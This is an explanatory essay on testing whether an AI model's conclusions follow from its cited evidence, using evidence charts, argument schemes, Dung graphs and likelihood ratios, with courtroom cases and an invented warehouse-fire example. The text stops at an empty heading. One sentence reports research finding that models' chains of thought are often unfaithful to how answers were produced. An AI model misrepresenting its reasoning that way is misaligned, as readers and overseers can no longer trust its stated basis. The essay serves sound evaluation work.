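# Checking whether an AI's conclusion is supported by its stated evidence

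## What does it mean for stated evidence to support a conclusion?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. (The word "model" also covers AI systems built on such a program.) When someone asks a model why a machine failed or whether a contract is valid, it usually gives a conclusion and grounds for it, such as documents, measurements or other people's findings. Many models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language that comes before or with the answer. *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* (Bowers and Ludäscher, 2026) includes a short example in which a user asked whether 131 is a prime number. The model noted that none of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 divides 131, and that larger primes need not be checked because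 the square root of 131 is about 11.45, and answered yes.

People asked whether stated evidence supports a conclusion long before language models existed. Courts face this question at every trial. *The Logic of Forensic Proof* (Roberts and Aitken, 2014), a guide for judges, lawyers and forensic scientists, analyzes the everyday reasoning that leads a jury from evidence to a verdict. Philosophers have studied much the same reasoning when asking what justifies a belief.

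### Truth, support and basis

When a model states evidence for a conclusion, we can ask three separate questions: whether the conclusion is true (truth), whether the stated evidence supports it (support), and whether that evidence led the model to it (basis). People confuse these questions, probably because the answer to all three is yes in an ordinary good case.

Roberts and Aitken use a short exchange to show that whether a statement is true is separate from whether evidence supports it. One person asks another the time, and the other looks down at her wrist and replies "half-past one". Suppose she has no watch and guesses correctly. Her answer is true, but nothing supports it. Suppose instead that she is wearing a watch but keeps it fifteen minutes fast to avoid being late to meetings. The listener now has good grounds for a false belief. The listener is mistaken but not unreasonable,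 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) draws the same distinction for anyone who follows misleading evidence.

Basis is harder to see. In the standard example, the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer whose client has committed seven murders and is accused of an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and a reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that does show this. But he badly wants to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been found, and only his faith in the cards can overcome that wish. If he presents the reasoning in court without mentioning the cards, his stated evidence supports his conclusion but is not what convinced him. If the reasoning had depended on a cleverly forged document, it could still have supported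 the claim of innocence even though the client was guilty. If the lawyer had nothing but the cards and admitted it, he would be honest about his basis but have no support for his conclusion, whether or not the client was guilty.

Lehrer thought that the good reasoning could give this lawyer knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, Alvin Goldman replied that a man whose belief comes solely from the cards neither knows nor justifiably believes that his client is innocent. They disagree about the lawyer's knowledge and justification, but the court can check the reasoning for itself, and the cards don't affect whether it holds. Bondy and Carter also point out in *Well-Founded Belief* that a bad basis doesn't make a belief false.

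Bowers and Ludäscher turn that separation into a design rule for AI. A model should give evidence with its answer that an outsider can check without trusting the model, partly because research they cite finds that chains of thought are often unfaithful to the process that produced the answer. Such evidence is most of what a reader needs to decide whether to act on one answer, but it is not enough to predict how the model will do on the next hundred questions. A lawyer who goes by the cards was lucky to find a sound argument, and there is no reason to expect one next time.

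### From an evidence item to a claim

An evidence item is one report, document, observation or result that someone offers for or against a conclusion. A support link is a claimed relation in which an evidence item, or a claim already reached, makes another claim more credible. US federal courts use a similar idea to decide what a jury may hear. Under *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence*, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable.

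A link between evidence and a conclusion usually depends on other assumptions. To get from "she replied half-past one" to "it was half-past one", Roberts and Aitken list eleven propositions, and warn that the list is incomplete. The propositions include that she believed what she said, that she had formed the belief by consulting her watch, that she could tell the time, that nothing stopped her from reading the dial properly on this occasion, and that the watch was working and set correctly. Nobody in the story has given evidence for the last three, but the conclusion doesn't follow if any of them is false.

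Some of the eleven propositions are not about this woman. One is that a person who looks at her wrist when asked the time is almost certainly consulting a watch. That is a generalisation, a usually unstated assumption about how the world works that justifies a support link. (The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called it a warrant.) Generalisations are worth spelling out, even if doing so can look slightly ridiculous, because one that is sound where a person learned it can be poor where someone else applies it. People once carried pocket watches on chains, and many now tell the time by phone. Roberts and Aitken also note that "half-past one" usually means the afternoon, and that this is a less safe assumption in a country with late dinners and a livelier night.

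### Guarantees and degrees

In deductive support, the evidence guarantees the claim, so the claim cannot be false if the evidence is true. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal. Bowers and Ludäscher give a mathematical example. They asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 474,397,531 is prime, and kept pressing for better evidence than its own assertion. The model produced a Pratt certificate, a compact proof that a number N is prime. The certificate factors N − 1 into primes, here 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and supplies a number *a* for which *a* raised to the power N − 1 leaves remainder 1 when divided by N, while *a* raised to the power (N − 1)/*p* does not, for any prime *p* in the list. Only a prime N has such an *a*. Checking this takes elementary arithmetic, and the model eventually wrote the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every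 step. Because the proof is deductive, nothing learned later about the number can undo the result.

Most evidence gives a conclusion only evidential support, which means that it makes the conclusion more credible, to some degree, but new facts can defeat it. For example, someone who sees a wall that looks grey is usually entitled to believe that it is grey. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes a long philosophical tradition that required good reasoning to be deductively valid. The tradition collapsed once philosophers recognised how many familiar kinds of reasoning justify their conclusions without being valid. New premises may force us to withdraw a conclusion that rests on evidential support, whereas anything that follows deductively from a set of premises still follows when more are added, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains.

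Roberts and Aitken give the example of a man who runs away from a British police officer. People who run from the police often have something to hide, so perhaps he does. But he turns out to have a phobia of uniforms, partly because he comes from a country where the police routinely extort money from innocent people. He still ran, but his running is no longer much evidence that he has something to hide.

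One can make the argument deductive by stating the generalisation as "everyone who runs from the police has something to hide". The conclusion then follows necessarily, but the generalisation is now false. The doubt has moved from the step into the premise, and a checker who looks only at whether steps are valid will miss it. A formally valid argument from a model therefore deserves no special trust outside subjects like mathematics, where someone can establish the premises.

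Further evidence can defeat the support for a conclusion in different ways. In an example from the *Evidence* entry, a man says his name is Fritz, which is normally good reason to believe it. Evidence that he is a pathological liar breaks the connection between his saying so and its being true, without suggesting any other name. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. A credible second witness who says the man's name is Leopold provides a rebutting defeater, which is a direct reason to think the claim false. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If it turns out that a sworn enemy fabricated the story about the man's lying, his original testimony regains its force. The entry therefore holds that whether a belief is justified depends on a person's total evidence, not just one favourable part of it.

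Evidence can also support a conclusion without supporting it enough. The "any tendency" test in Rule 401 is a very low bar, suited to deciding what a jury may hear but useless for deciding what it should conclude. The US Supreme Court case *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) shows the difference. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, had worked for years with his hands in transformer fluid, some of it contaminated with industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts testified that the exposure was likely responsible for his cancer. They cited studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected massive, highly concentrated doses of PCBs into their stomachs or abdominal cavities. Joiner was an adult, his exposure was far smaller, and his cancer was of another type. The experts also cited four studies of exposed people, which were no better. In one, the researchers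 saw no grounds for blaming exposure at the plant they studied. Another found an increase in lung cancer deaths that was not statistically significant, a third never mentioned PCBs, and in the fourth the subjects had also swallowed toxic rice oil.

The trial judge refused to admit the testimony, and the Supreme Court held that this was within the judge's discretion, since a court may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". The Court asked whether these studies supported this opinion. It did not hold that PCBs are harmless, that they had not harmed Joiner, or that animal studies can never support an opinion about people.

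A similar test may soon apply to models. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes a draft Rule 707 for US federal courts. It covers AI output that a party offers without an expert to vouch for it, if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a witness. The party would have to show, among other things, that the output "is based on sufficient facts or data". As of May 2026 the committee was not recommending action on the draft and planned to study it further. The quoted phrase covers both support (whether the facts or data are sufficient) and basis (whether the output is based on them). Lawyers can examine both by cross-examining a human expert, but Furman notes that an AI process cannot be cross-examined.

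### Three faults in one answer

In an invented case, a warehouse has burned and someone asks a model for the cause. The model concludes that a faulty charger caused the fire. It cites a news article, an insurer's memo, and an investigator's report that the fire began at the charging bench. The article and the memo are both based on the report. The model's files also contain a power log, which the answer never mentions. According to the log, the circuit that feeds the bench was off for the 90 minutes before the fire.

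The most visible of the answer's three faults is that it moves from where the fire started to what caused it. The report places the start of the fire at the charging bench but gives no cause. To conclude that a charger was faulty, the model needs a generalisation such as "fires that begin at a charging bench are nearly always the charger's fault", and it neither states one nor gives any reason to accept one. This is an unsupported step: a move to a claim that the stated evidence and acceptable generalisations do not warrant. The report does make a charger fault more likely than it was before, so it would pass Rule 401. It would also be fair to conclude from it that the charger is one possible cause, but not to assert flatly that a faulty charger caused the fire. How strong a conclusion the evidence can support depends on which generalisations are acceptable. That is a judgement about fires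 and chargers, and two competent investigators could differ over it. A chart that sets out every link from evidence to conclusion can make the missing generalisation visible, but somebody still has to know whether it is true.

The three cited documents provide only one independent reason to believe that the fire began at the bench, because the journalist and the insurer were repeating what the investigator had found. Double counting means treating evidence items that share a source as if they were independent, which overstates their joint weight. (Likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the evidence is under rival hypotheses, can be used to quantify the overstatement.) A model could list all three documents without double counting if it added that two of them repeat the first. If the insurer had sent its own engineer to examine the bench, the memo would have provided additional evidence.

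The power log is ignored contrary evidence, which means evidence against the conclusion that was available to the reasoner but that the reasoner left out or gave no weight. If only the electricity company had held the log, the model's answer would have been incomplete, but its reasoning would not have been at fault. But the model had the log in its files. The log doesn't affect the investigator's finding about where the fire began, but it makes the charger a much less likely cause, because the circuit was dead. The conclusion could still be true, since the log's clock may be wrong, or a charger fault may have started something smouldering before the power went off. An answer that mentioned the log and argued for one of these explanations could still be wrong, but it would not have ignored contrary evidence.

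Correcting one of these faults doesn't correct the others. If the answer no longer cited the article and the memo, the step from bench to charger would be just as weak and the log would still be missing. The faults also differ in what a checker, whether a person or a program, needs in order to find them. A careful reader can spot the leap from place to cause in the answer itself. To discover that the article and the memo depend on the report, the reader has to open them and see where their information came from. To find the power log, the checker needs the files the model had, because the log can't be found from the answer and its three cited documents.

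## How does a chart of the evidence expose a missing step or an unanswered objection?

In 1913 John Henry Wigmore, dean of Northwestern University's law school, published a method for drawing the reasoning in a legal case. In a Wigmore chart, or evidence chart, every claim gets a number and a place on the page, and a line joins two claims only where someone argues that one makes the other more credible. The writer has to decide where each line starts and ends, whereas in prose they can put "so" between two sentences without saying how the first leads to the second.

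### Drawing the chart

The person making the chart first writes down the final proposition, which the whole case has to establish. She then writes each claim in the evidence as a separate numbered sentence and adds the intermediate claims that lead from the evidence to the final proposition. Wigmore called the result a key list. The numbers then go on the chart, with the final proposition at the top, the evidence at the bottom, and arrows from each claim up to whatever it supports.

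Lines also run sideways, linking a claim to facts on its left that would explain it away and to facts on its right that rule out such an explanation, and so corroborate the claim. *Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) reproduces part of Wigmore's chart of a 1901 case in which the prosecution said that Umilian had murdered Jedrusik. One claim on the chart is that Umilian felt a murderous desire for revenge. The reason below it is that Jedrusik had written to a priest, falsely accusing Umilian of planning bigamy, and the priest had at first refused to perform Umilian's wedding. The objection to the left is that the wedding went ahead, so Umilian would not have felt much desire for revenge. The two replies to the right are that the men remained in daily contact, so Umilian must have stayed resentful, and that the wife stayed on too, so the men probably remained jealous of each other.

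If the prosecution had no reply to the objection, the chart would have the objection to the left of the claim and nothing to the right. Goodwin, who has helped students draw such charts, recommends looking for this kind of gap. The check finds unanswered objections, but it doesn't show whether an answer is any good. For example, "The wound must have rankled" is a guess about Umilian's temper, but it fills the space on the right just as strong evidence would.

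Wigmore used twenty-two symbols just to record how strong he thought each piece of reasoning was, and the notation put many readers off. Terence Anderson, David Schum and William Twining later produced a simpler version, which Roberts and Aitken set out in seven steps with fewer than ten symbols. First, the analyst settles her standpoint, meaning who she is, what stage the case has reached, and what she wants to find out. A detective can still look for more evidence, but an appeal judge usually can't. Second, she words the final proposition carefully, since "A murdered V" may be true when "the admissible evidence proves that A murdered V" is false. Third, she breaks it into the propositions that must all hold if it is true. For murder, these are that V is dead, that A caused the death, that A did so intentionally, and that A had no lawful justification or excuse.

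The fourth step is to write a provisional theory of the case, a sentence or two about who did what, which helps her see what is in dispute. She then records the evidence (the fifth step) and draws the chart alongside its key list (the sixth), revising each as the other changes. The seventh step is a separate check of the finished chart.

Breaking down the final proposition can reveal a gap before any evidence goes on the chart. If A killed V, A had an opportunity, either by being there or by having some way to kill from a distance. Roberts and Aitken point out that an alibi putting A a hundred miles away rules out only the first possibility. Someone who writes "A has an alibi, so A is innocent" has left out the step that the killer had to be there, which may well be false in a poisoning case.

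For the final check, Roberts and Aitken suggest reading the chart in both directions. Each arrow should make sense as "because" going down and as "and therefore" going up. Every path must also end in a suitable stopping point, such as an evidence item, a generalisation, or an assumption that the analyst has openly marked as one. An ordinary claim with nothing beneath it has no support. In the chapter *The chart method* (2009) of their textbook *Analysis of Evidence*, Anderson, Schum and Twining add that the analyst should build the best argument she can against the final proposition as well as for it, and put both in one structure.

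### Putting the generalisation into words

Charting can also expose an unstated premise. In *A comparison of graphical methods*, Dawid, Dotto and colleagues (2024) charted some of the evidence from the first trial of Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito for the 2007 murder of Meredith Kercher. That court convicted both, and Italy's supreme court cleared them in 2015. The researchers examined whether a kitchen knife from Sollecito's flat was the murder weapon, leaving aside the disputed DNA evidence. They listed 49 propositions from the court's judgment and found none that bore directly on whether this knife had killed Kercher. They had to use a weaker proposition, that the knife was consistent with her wounds, which would also be true of many other knives.

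Twenty of the 49 propositions had no bearing even on that. For example, a police inspector had falsely told Knox that there was blood on the knife, and the court treated her worry about this as evidence that the knife might be the weapon. Dawid and colleagues could not connect her worry to the wounds.

The researchers were able to connect another claim in the chart, but only by adding a premise. A defence expert testified that the weapon had entered the larger wound at least two or three times. On its own, this is no reason to doubt that Sollecito's knife made the wound. The argument also seems to depend on the fatal knife being smaller than Sollecito's. The researchers added that premise to the chart, which gives anyone who doubts the argument a specific claim to dispute.

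The missing premise is often a generalisation. "This witness is related to the defendant, so his testimony is biased" depends on something like "people give biased testimony about their relatives". Once someone writes that down, others can ask how often it is true and whether it holds for a cousin who hasn't spoken to the defendant in years.

Scholars disagree about whether Wigmore wanted generalisations on the chart. Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, says that Wigmore suggested recording them as the justification for each step. According to Goodwin, Wigmore wanted them left out unless something more than common experience supported them, such as an expert's testimony. He argued that stating a generalisation only moves the difficulty, because the court must still decide whether to accept it. But moving the difficulty can help, because a generalisation can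 be easier to investigate than whether one claim "follows" from another. For example, a fire service may have figures on how often fires at charging benches are caused by the charger.

Goodwin has a better objection, based on an example from the Roman teacher Quintilian. A man has blood on his cloak, and someone concludes that he was involved in a stabbing. The generalisation would be that people with bloody cloaks have probably been involved in stabbings. That is false, yet the blood does seem to be some evidence. Goodwin would ask instead how else the blood could have got there. Perhaps the man sacrificed a chicken, but a neighbour testifies that he is an atheist who never sacrifices. Perhaps he had a nosebleed, but a doctor has examined his nose and found nothing wrong with it. The argument gets stronger as each alternative fails.

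Writing out the generalisation shows a checker that the blood alone isn't enough to support the conclusion, and listing the alternatives shows what further evidence would help. In Goodwin's approach, a step belongs on the chart only if there is some doubt for it to overcome, which also gives the checker a rule for when to stop adding steps.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin included both the step from evidence to conclusion and possible objections to it in the scheme he set out in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In this scheme, an argument goes from data to a claim by way of a warrant (the generalisation). In his best-known example, the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the claim is that Harry is presumably a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and its backing is the nationality laws of the time. The qualifier "presumably" indicates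 how firmly the data support the claim. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the step would fail, such as both of Harry's parents being foreigners.

*Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool* (Leclerc, Vergès and Vial, 2022) describes training French judges in a method based on Wigmore's. It likens Toulmin's warrants to Wigmore's corroborating facts, and Toulmin's rebuttals to Wigmore's explaining facts. The likeness is closer for rebuttals, because a corroborating fact is about one particular case, while a warrant is a general rule that could apply to other cases too.

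### Standard questions for witnesses and experts

Some support links are so common that people have drawn up standard lists of doubts about them. For the link from a witness's words to the event, Schum asks whether the witness believes what she says (truthfulness), whether she based that belief on what she saw or heard rather than on what she expected or wanted (objectivity), and whether her senses were good enough, in the conditions at the time, to get it right (ability to observe). A single arrow from "she says it happened" to "it happened" therefore becomes three arrows, and evidence against the witness may affect only one of them.

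Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane applied this kind of analysis to the case of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, whom a Massachusetts court convicted in 1921 of murdering a payroll guard. A factory worker named Pelser testified that he had heard shots, looked out of a window and seen Sacco at the scene. A colleague testified that several workers, including Pelser, had dived under a workbench when the shots were fired. If Pelser was under the bench, he could not have seen the street, so the colleague's testimony is a reason to doubt Pelser's, though it isn't direct evidence about who shot the guard. Schum calls this ancillary evidence, meaning evidence about the strength of other evidence. He and Kadane charted 395 items of evidence and classed 231 of them as ancillary.

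Argument schemes extend the idea to other common kinds of argument. A scheme is a template for an argument, and the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his co-authors attached a list of critical questions to each one. Their scheme for expert opinion has two premises: that a person is an expert in some field, and that she asserts a claim belonging to that field. The conclusion is that the claim is true, though further information can overturn it. There are six critical questions:

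- How credible is she as an expert?
- Is she an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?
- What exactly did she say that implies the claim?
- Is she personally trustworthy?
- Is the claim consistent with what other experts say?
- Does she base it on evidence?

For the warehouse fire, the third question reveals the most serious weakness, because the investigator never said what caused the fire. The sixth question would have exposed the problem with the experts' reliance on studies of infant mice in *Joiner*. The questions help because a checker can work through them without already suspecting that something is wrong, but someone still has to find the answers.

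### Charting the warehouse fire

In the warehouse example, the model concluded that a faulty charger had caused the fire, citing an investigator's report, a news article and an insurer's memo. A checker could turn its answer into this key list:

| No. | Proposition | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A faulty charger caused the fire (final proposition) | 2, if 6 holds |
| 2 | The fire began at the charging bench | 3, 4 and 5 |
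| 3 | The investigator's report places the start of the fire at the bench | The document |
| 4 | The news article places it there | The document |
| 5 | The insurer's memo places it there | The document |
| 6 | Fires that begin at a charging bench are nearly always the charger's fault (generalisation) | Nothing |
| 7 | A charger at the bench had a fault | Nothing |
| 8 | That charger had power when the fire started, or shortly before | Nothing |

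The model's answer contains only the first five propositions. The checker adds proposition 6 by asking what would justify the step from 2 to 1, and propositions 7 and 8 by asking what else must be true if a faulty charger caused the fire.

The chart shows that most of the answer's evidence is about where the fire started, and that the three propositions that would connect the place to the cause have no evidence beneath them. The model could try to support this step by finding figures on charging-bench fires for number 6, or an examination of the chargers for number 7.

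Double counting is harder to see, and the chart at first obscures it further. Three documents sit beneath proposition 2, each with its own arrow, so the claim looks well corroborated. A checker who asks the last of the critical questions about each document will find that the article and the memo rely on the investigator's report, which leaves only one source. She should then redraw the chart so that the article and the memo point to "the investigator found that the fire began at the bench", and a single arrow runs from there to proposition 2.

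The power log, which records the bench's circuit as off before the fire, is missing from the chart because the model's answer didn't mention it. This is the most serious limit of using charts to check AI systems. A chart contains only what somebody has put into it, so a one-sided selection of evidence can produce a tidy chart with no unanswered objections.

But proposition 8 has nothing beneath it, and a record of the power supply is an obvious place to look for support. A checker with access to the model's files would have a reason to search for such a record, and would find the log. She would have had less reason to look if she had stopped at proposition 6. Whether a chart leads a checker to the missing evidence therefore depends on how finely she breaks down the final proposition and what she knows about the subject. Most people know that chargers need electricity, but few could write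 the equivalent of proposition 8 for a question about drug interactions.

### Attacking a claim and attacking a link

The log clearly counts against the model's conclusion, but it could do so in two ways. Like the evidence about Fritz's name, it could rebut a claim or undercut a support link, as the workbench testimony undercuts the link from Pelser's words to what happened. On a chart, a rebutting attack points at a claim and an undercutting attack points at an arrow. "The circuit was dead, so no charger caused the fire" rebuts the model's conclusion. "The circuit was dead, so the fire's starting at the bench is no sign of a charger fault" undercuts the link from place to cause. An answer to one attack may not answer the other. If an engineer showed that chargers can smoulder for two hours after losing power, the rebuttal would be much weaker, but blaming the charger would still require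 a reason.

When attacking arguments are themselves attacked, it soon becomes hard to track which arguments remain acceptable. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to work this out without examining the arguments' content. A Dung graph consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. A set of arguments *defends* an argument if each of that argument's attackers is attacked by a member of the set. To find the grounded extension, the most cautious set of acceptable arguments, one starts with the empty set and finds every argument it defends. One then finds every argument that this new set defends, and repeats the process until the set stops changing. If F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, the grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

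Suppose that the warehouse case contains these three arguments:

- A: The fire began at the charging bench, so a faulty charger caused it.
- B: The log has the circuit off before the fire, so the place where it began is no sign of a charger fault.
- C: According to a maintenance note, the log's clock is wrong by two hours, so the log can't tell us when the circuit was off.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The empty set defends only arguments that nothing attacks, so F(∅) = {C}. The set {C} also defends A, because C attacks B, A's only attacker, so F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C} and the model's argument is accepted.

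Now suppose that someone finds a fourth argument:

- D: The note is about an old clock that was replaced before the fire, so it is no guide to the times in this log.

D attacks C, and nothing attacks D, so this time F(∅) = {D}. The set {D} defends B, whose only attacker is C, so F({D}) = {B, D}. Applying F again adds nothing, because B attacks A and neither B nor D attacks B. The grounded extension is now {B, D}, which no longer includes the model's argument. A fact about a clock reversed the result without any new evidence about the fire itself.

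By design, the method accepts neither side of a tie. If "a faulty charger caused the fire" and "no charger caused the fire" rebut each other and there are no other arguments, each has an attacker, so the empty set defends neither and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defined less cautious rules, under which a reasoner may accept either side but not both. Later systems often let an attack succeed only if the attacking argument is at least as strong as its target, so someone has to judge the strength of both.

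The computation is exact, and anyone can do it by hand for a graph of this size, but it takes the list of attacks as given. Before drawing an arrow from the maintenance note to the log, someone has to check the clocks and paperwork to see whether the note really casts doubt on the log. The method also can't make up for an argument that nobody entered. If the model's files contain the log but the graph contains only A, nothing attacks A and the grounded extension is {A}.

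### Testing whole stories

Goodwin found that Wigmore's charts work well when the question is whether X did it, but less well when the rival theory is that Y did it and framed X. The defence then replies to every piece of testimony that Y arranged it. The person drawing the chart must either attach the entire plot to each item or write "Y framed X" over and over. Either way, a reader can no longer judge the case by looking for unanswered objections.

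Floris Bex, working with Peter van Koppen, Henry Prakken and Bart Verheij, developed a method better suited to such cases, and they set it out in *A hybrid formal theory of arguments, stories and criminal evidence* (2010). Each theory becomes a story, meaning a series of events joined by claims about what caused what. Arguments based on the evidence then support or attack particular events and causal links within the story. The analyst compares the stories by how much of the evidence each one accounts for, how much contradicts it, and which of its events have no evidence behind them. She also asks whether each story is coherent, which covers whether it is complete, free of contradictions and plausible given how the world usually works. (Intelligence analysts have a simpler tool for comparing explanations, a table called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses.)

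In the warehouse case, the model's story is that a charger developed a fault, overheated and set the bench alight. The investigator's report supports the last event, but nothing supports the first two, and the log counts against them. A rival story might be that the power failed, someone lit a candle to keep working at the bench, and the candle fell over. This fits both the report and the log, but nobody has mentioned a candle. The comparison doesn't settle what caused the fire, but it suggests asking who was in the building. It also shows that a good story needs checking, because the detail that makes it feel complete, here the candle, may have no evidence.

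Stories also have an order in time, which Wigmore's charts don't represent. Tillers and Schum complain that his theory works only if the issues and the evidence stay fixed. For the Kercher case, Dawid and colleagues tried another approach, a diagram called a chain event graph, which branches wherever events could have gone differently. It began with four possibilities: Sollecito's knife made both wounds, neither, only the larger, or only the smaller. Each branch then continued through later events, such as whether somebody washed the knife. The drawback is that the diagram gets large, because it needs a separate path for every combination of events that someone takes seriously.

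### Different charts and the strength of links

Two careful people can chart the same evidence differently. In the Kercher study, separate teams drew the Wigmore charts, a Bayesian network (a diagram with probabilities attached) and the chain event graph from the same list of propositions, and each team produced slightly different arguments. Roberts and Aitken quote Tillers and Schum's remark that a science of proof is "more like a map of the mind than a map of the world". A chart is therefore useful as a record of one person's reasoning, but using it as a test is a problem because an answer might pass on one checker's chart and fail on another's.

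A chart also doesn't measure how strong a support link is. The arrow from a reliable eyewitness looks the same as the arrow from a friend with a doubtful alibi, and Roberts and Aitken warn that one good witness will often outweigh five bad alibis. Wigmore tried to deal with this by marking arrows as strong, doubtful or weak. Roberts and Aitken advise leaving such marks off because they record only the analyst's impressions, which can look like findings once they are on the page. Without the marks, the checker's redrawn warehouse chart shows that the article and the memo depend on the investigator's report, but not how much weaker the three documents are as evidence than three independent reports would be.

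## How does probability measure support and reveal double counting?

An arrow on an evidence chart shows that an investigator's report supports a claim about what caused a fire, but not how strongly. A checker can measure the strength with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Here, the ratio is how many times more probable the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

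*Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) gives the example of a murder suspect who left town on the first available plane. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that a guilty person would do this and a 10% chance that an innocent person would. The likelihood ratio is 20% / 10% = 2, so leaving town supports guilt. A ratio below 1 would support innocence, and a ratio of 1 would support neither.

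The juror doesn't have to believe that murderers usually flee, since on these figures four out of five don't. By the same reasoning, Quintilian's bloody cloak is some evidence of a stabbing, provided that people who have been in a stabbing are more likely to have blood on them than people who haven't.

Bayes' rule tells us what to do with the ratio. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 80% becomes 4:1. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true. There are two ways to work out the probability that H and E are both true, and they must agree:

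P(H | E) × P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H)

The same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds form of Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The odds after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before seeing it (the prior odds). If Tribe's juror already thought guilt twice as likely as innocence, the flight moves the odds from 2:1 to 4:1.

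### Why forensic scientists report only the ratio

Evidence can support a hypothesis and still leave it improbable. Saks and Kidd (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, borrow an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A cab is in a hit-and-run accident at night, in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness reports that the cab was blue, and tests show that in such light she gets the colour right 80% of the time. Her report is four times as probable if the cab was blue as if it was green. But the prior odds of blue to green were 15:85, and multiplying by 4 gives 60:85, so the probability that the cab was blue is 41%.

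Going straight from "four times as probable if the cab was blue" to "the cab was probably blue" is the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for experts in England and Wales, suggests a standard warning against this fallacy for their reports. The guidance leaves the judge or jury to decide whether a hypothesis is more likely than its rival, which depends on all the evidence. Likelihood ratios are also the basis of a guideline for nearly sixty European laboratories, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015).

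The work is divided this way because the laboratory and the court know different things. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) gives the example of a burglar who leaves DNA at the scene. If police found the suspect 500 metres away soon afterwards, with no alibi, a judge might start from a probability of 1 in 100 that the DNA is his. If the only link to him is a search of a national database, the starting probability should be far lower, perhaps one in a million. If the laboratory's likelihood ratio is 1,000, the posterior odds are about 10:1 for the man near the scene and 1:1,000 for the man from the database. The laboratory's finding is the same in both cases, so an analyst who chose the prior would in effect be deciding the case.

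She could also cause double counting if she raised her prior because the suspect was near the scene and the jury then weighed that fact too. Tribe sees the same danger in the criminal charge. A juror may assume that the prosecutor had good reasons for bringing it, then hear those reasons in court and count them again.

A model that answers only "a faulty charger caused the fire" has merged the ratio and the prior, so the reader can't tell how much of its confidence comes from the evidence it cites and how much from what it assumed beforehand.

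### Counting the warehouse reports

The warehouse case, with invented numbers, shows how much double counting can matter. Suppose that before any evidence, the odds that a faulty charger caused the fire were 1:4. The investigator's report that the fire began at the charging bench has a ratio of 4, perhaps because 80% of charger fires in such buildings start at the bench and 20% of other fires do. The power log, which records the bench's circuit as off before the fire, has a ratio of 1/10.

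| Evidence counted | Combined ratio | Odds for a faulty charger | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1:4 | 20% |
| Report, article and memo, as if independent | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 16:1 | 94% |
| Report, counted once | 4 | 1:1 | 50% |
| Report, counted once, and the power log | 4 × 1/10 = 0.4 | 1:10 | 9% |
| All three as if independent, and the power log | 64 × 1/10 = 6.4 | 1.6:1 | 62% |

The article and the memo add no support because they repeat the report. The right ratio for the article is P(article | report, H) / P(article | report, not H), which compares how probable the article was under H and under not H, given that the report already existed. A journalist who copies the report will write the same thing whatever caused the fire, so this ratio is 1.

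In the last row, the model includes the log and weights it correctly, but still favours the wrong side because it counts the report three times. Double-counted evidence can therefore outweigh contrary evidence even when the model leaves nothing out.

We can also use these numbers to measure the unsupported step from the bench to the charger. If stating the cause without qualification requires a probability of 95%, or odds of 19:1, the evidence would need a combined ratio of 76, but the report's evidence provides only 4.

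Multiplying ratios is legitimate only if the items of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that learning one doesn't change the probability of the other, whether we suppose the hypothesis true or false. Tribe gives an example in which multiplying would give the wrong answer. A robbery took fifteen minutes and happened between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning. One witness saw the accused in a car half a mile away at 3:10, and another saw him there at 3:20. Each sighting alone is incriminating because it puts him near the scene, but together they clear him because they leave no fifteen-minute gap in which he could have done it.

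*Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (Xu and Vinci, 2023) describes a mistaken assumption of independence at the 1999 trial of Sally Clark, a lawyer accused of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow put the probability of one sudden infant death at 1 in 8,543 and multiplied the figure by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for two. But brothers share genes and a home, so a second death may be much more probable after a first. If it were ten times as probable, the figure would be about 1 in 7.3 million. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. It would have to be compared with the probability that a mother murders two babies, which is also very low. Two statisticians later made that comparison, and both found sudden infant death the better explanation. Clark spent three years in jail before her second appeal succeeded.

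### Bayesian networks

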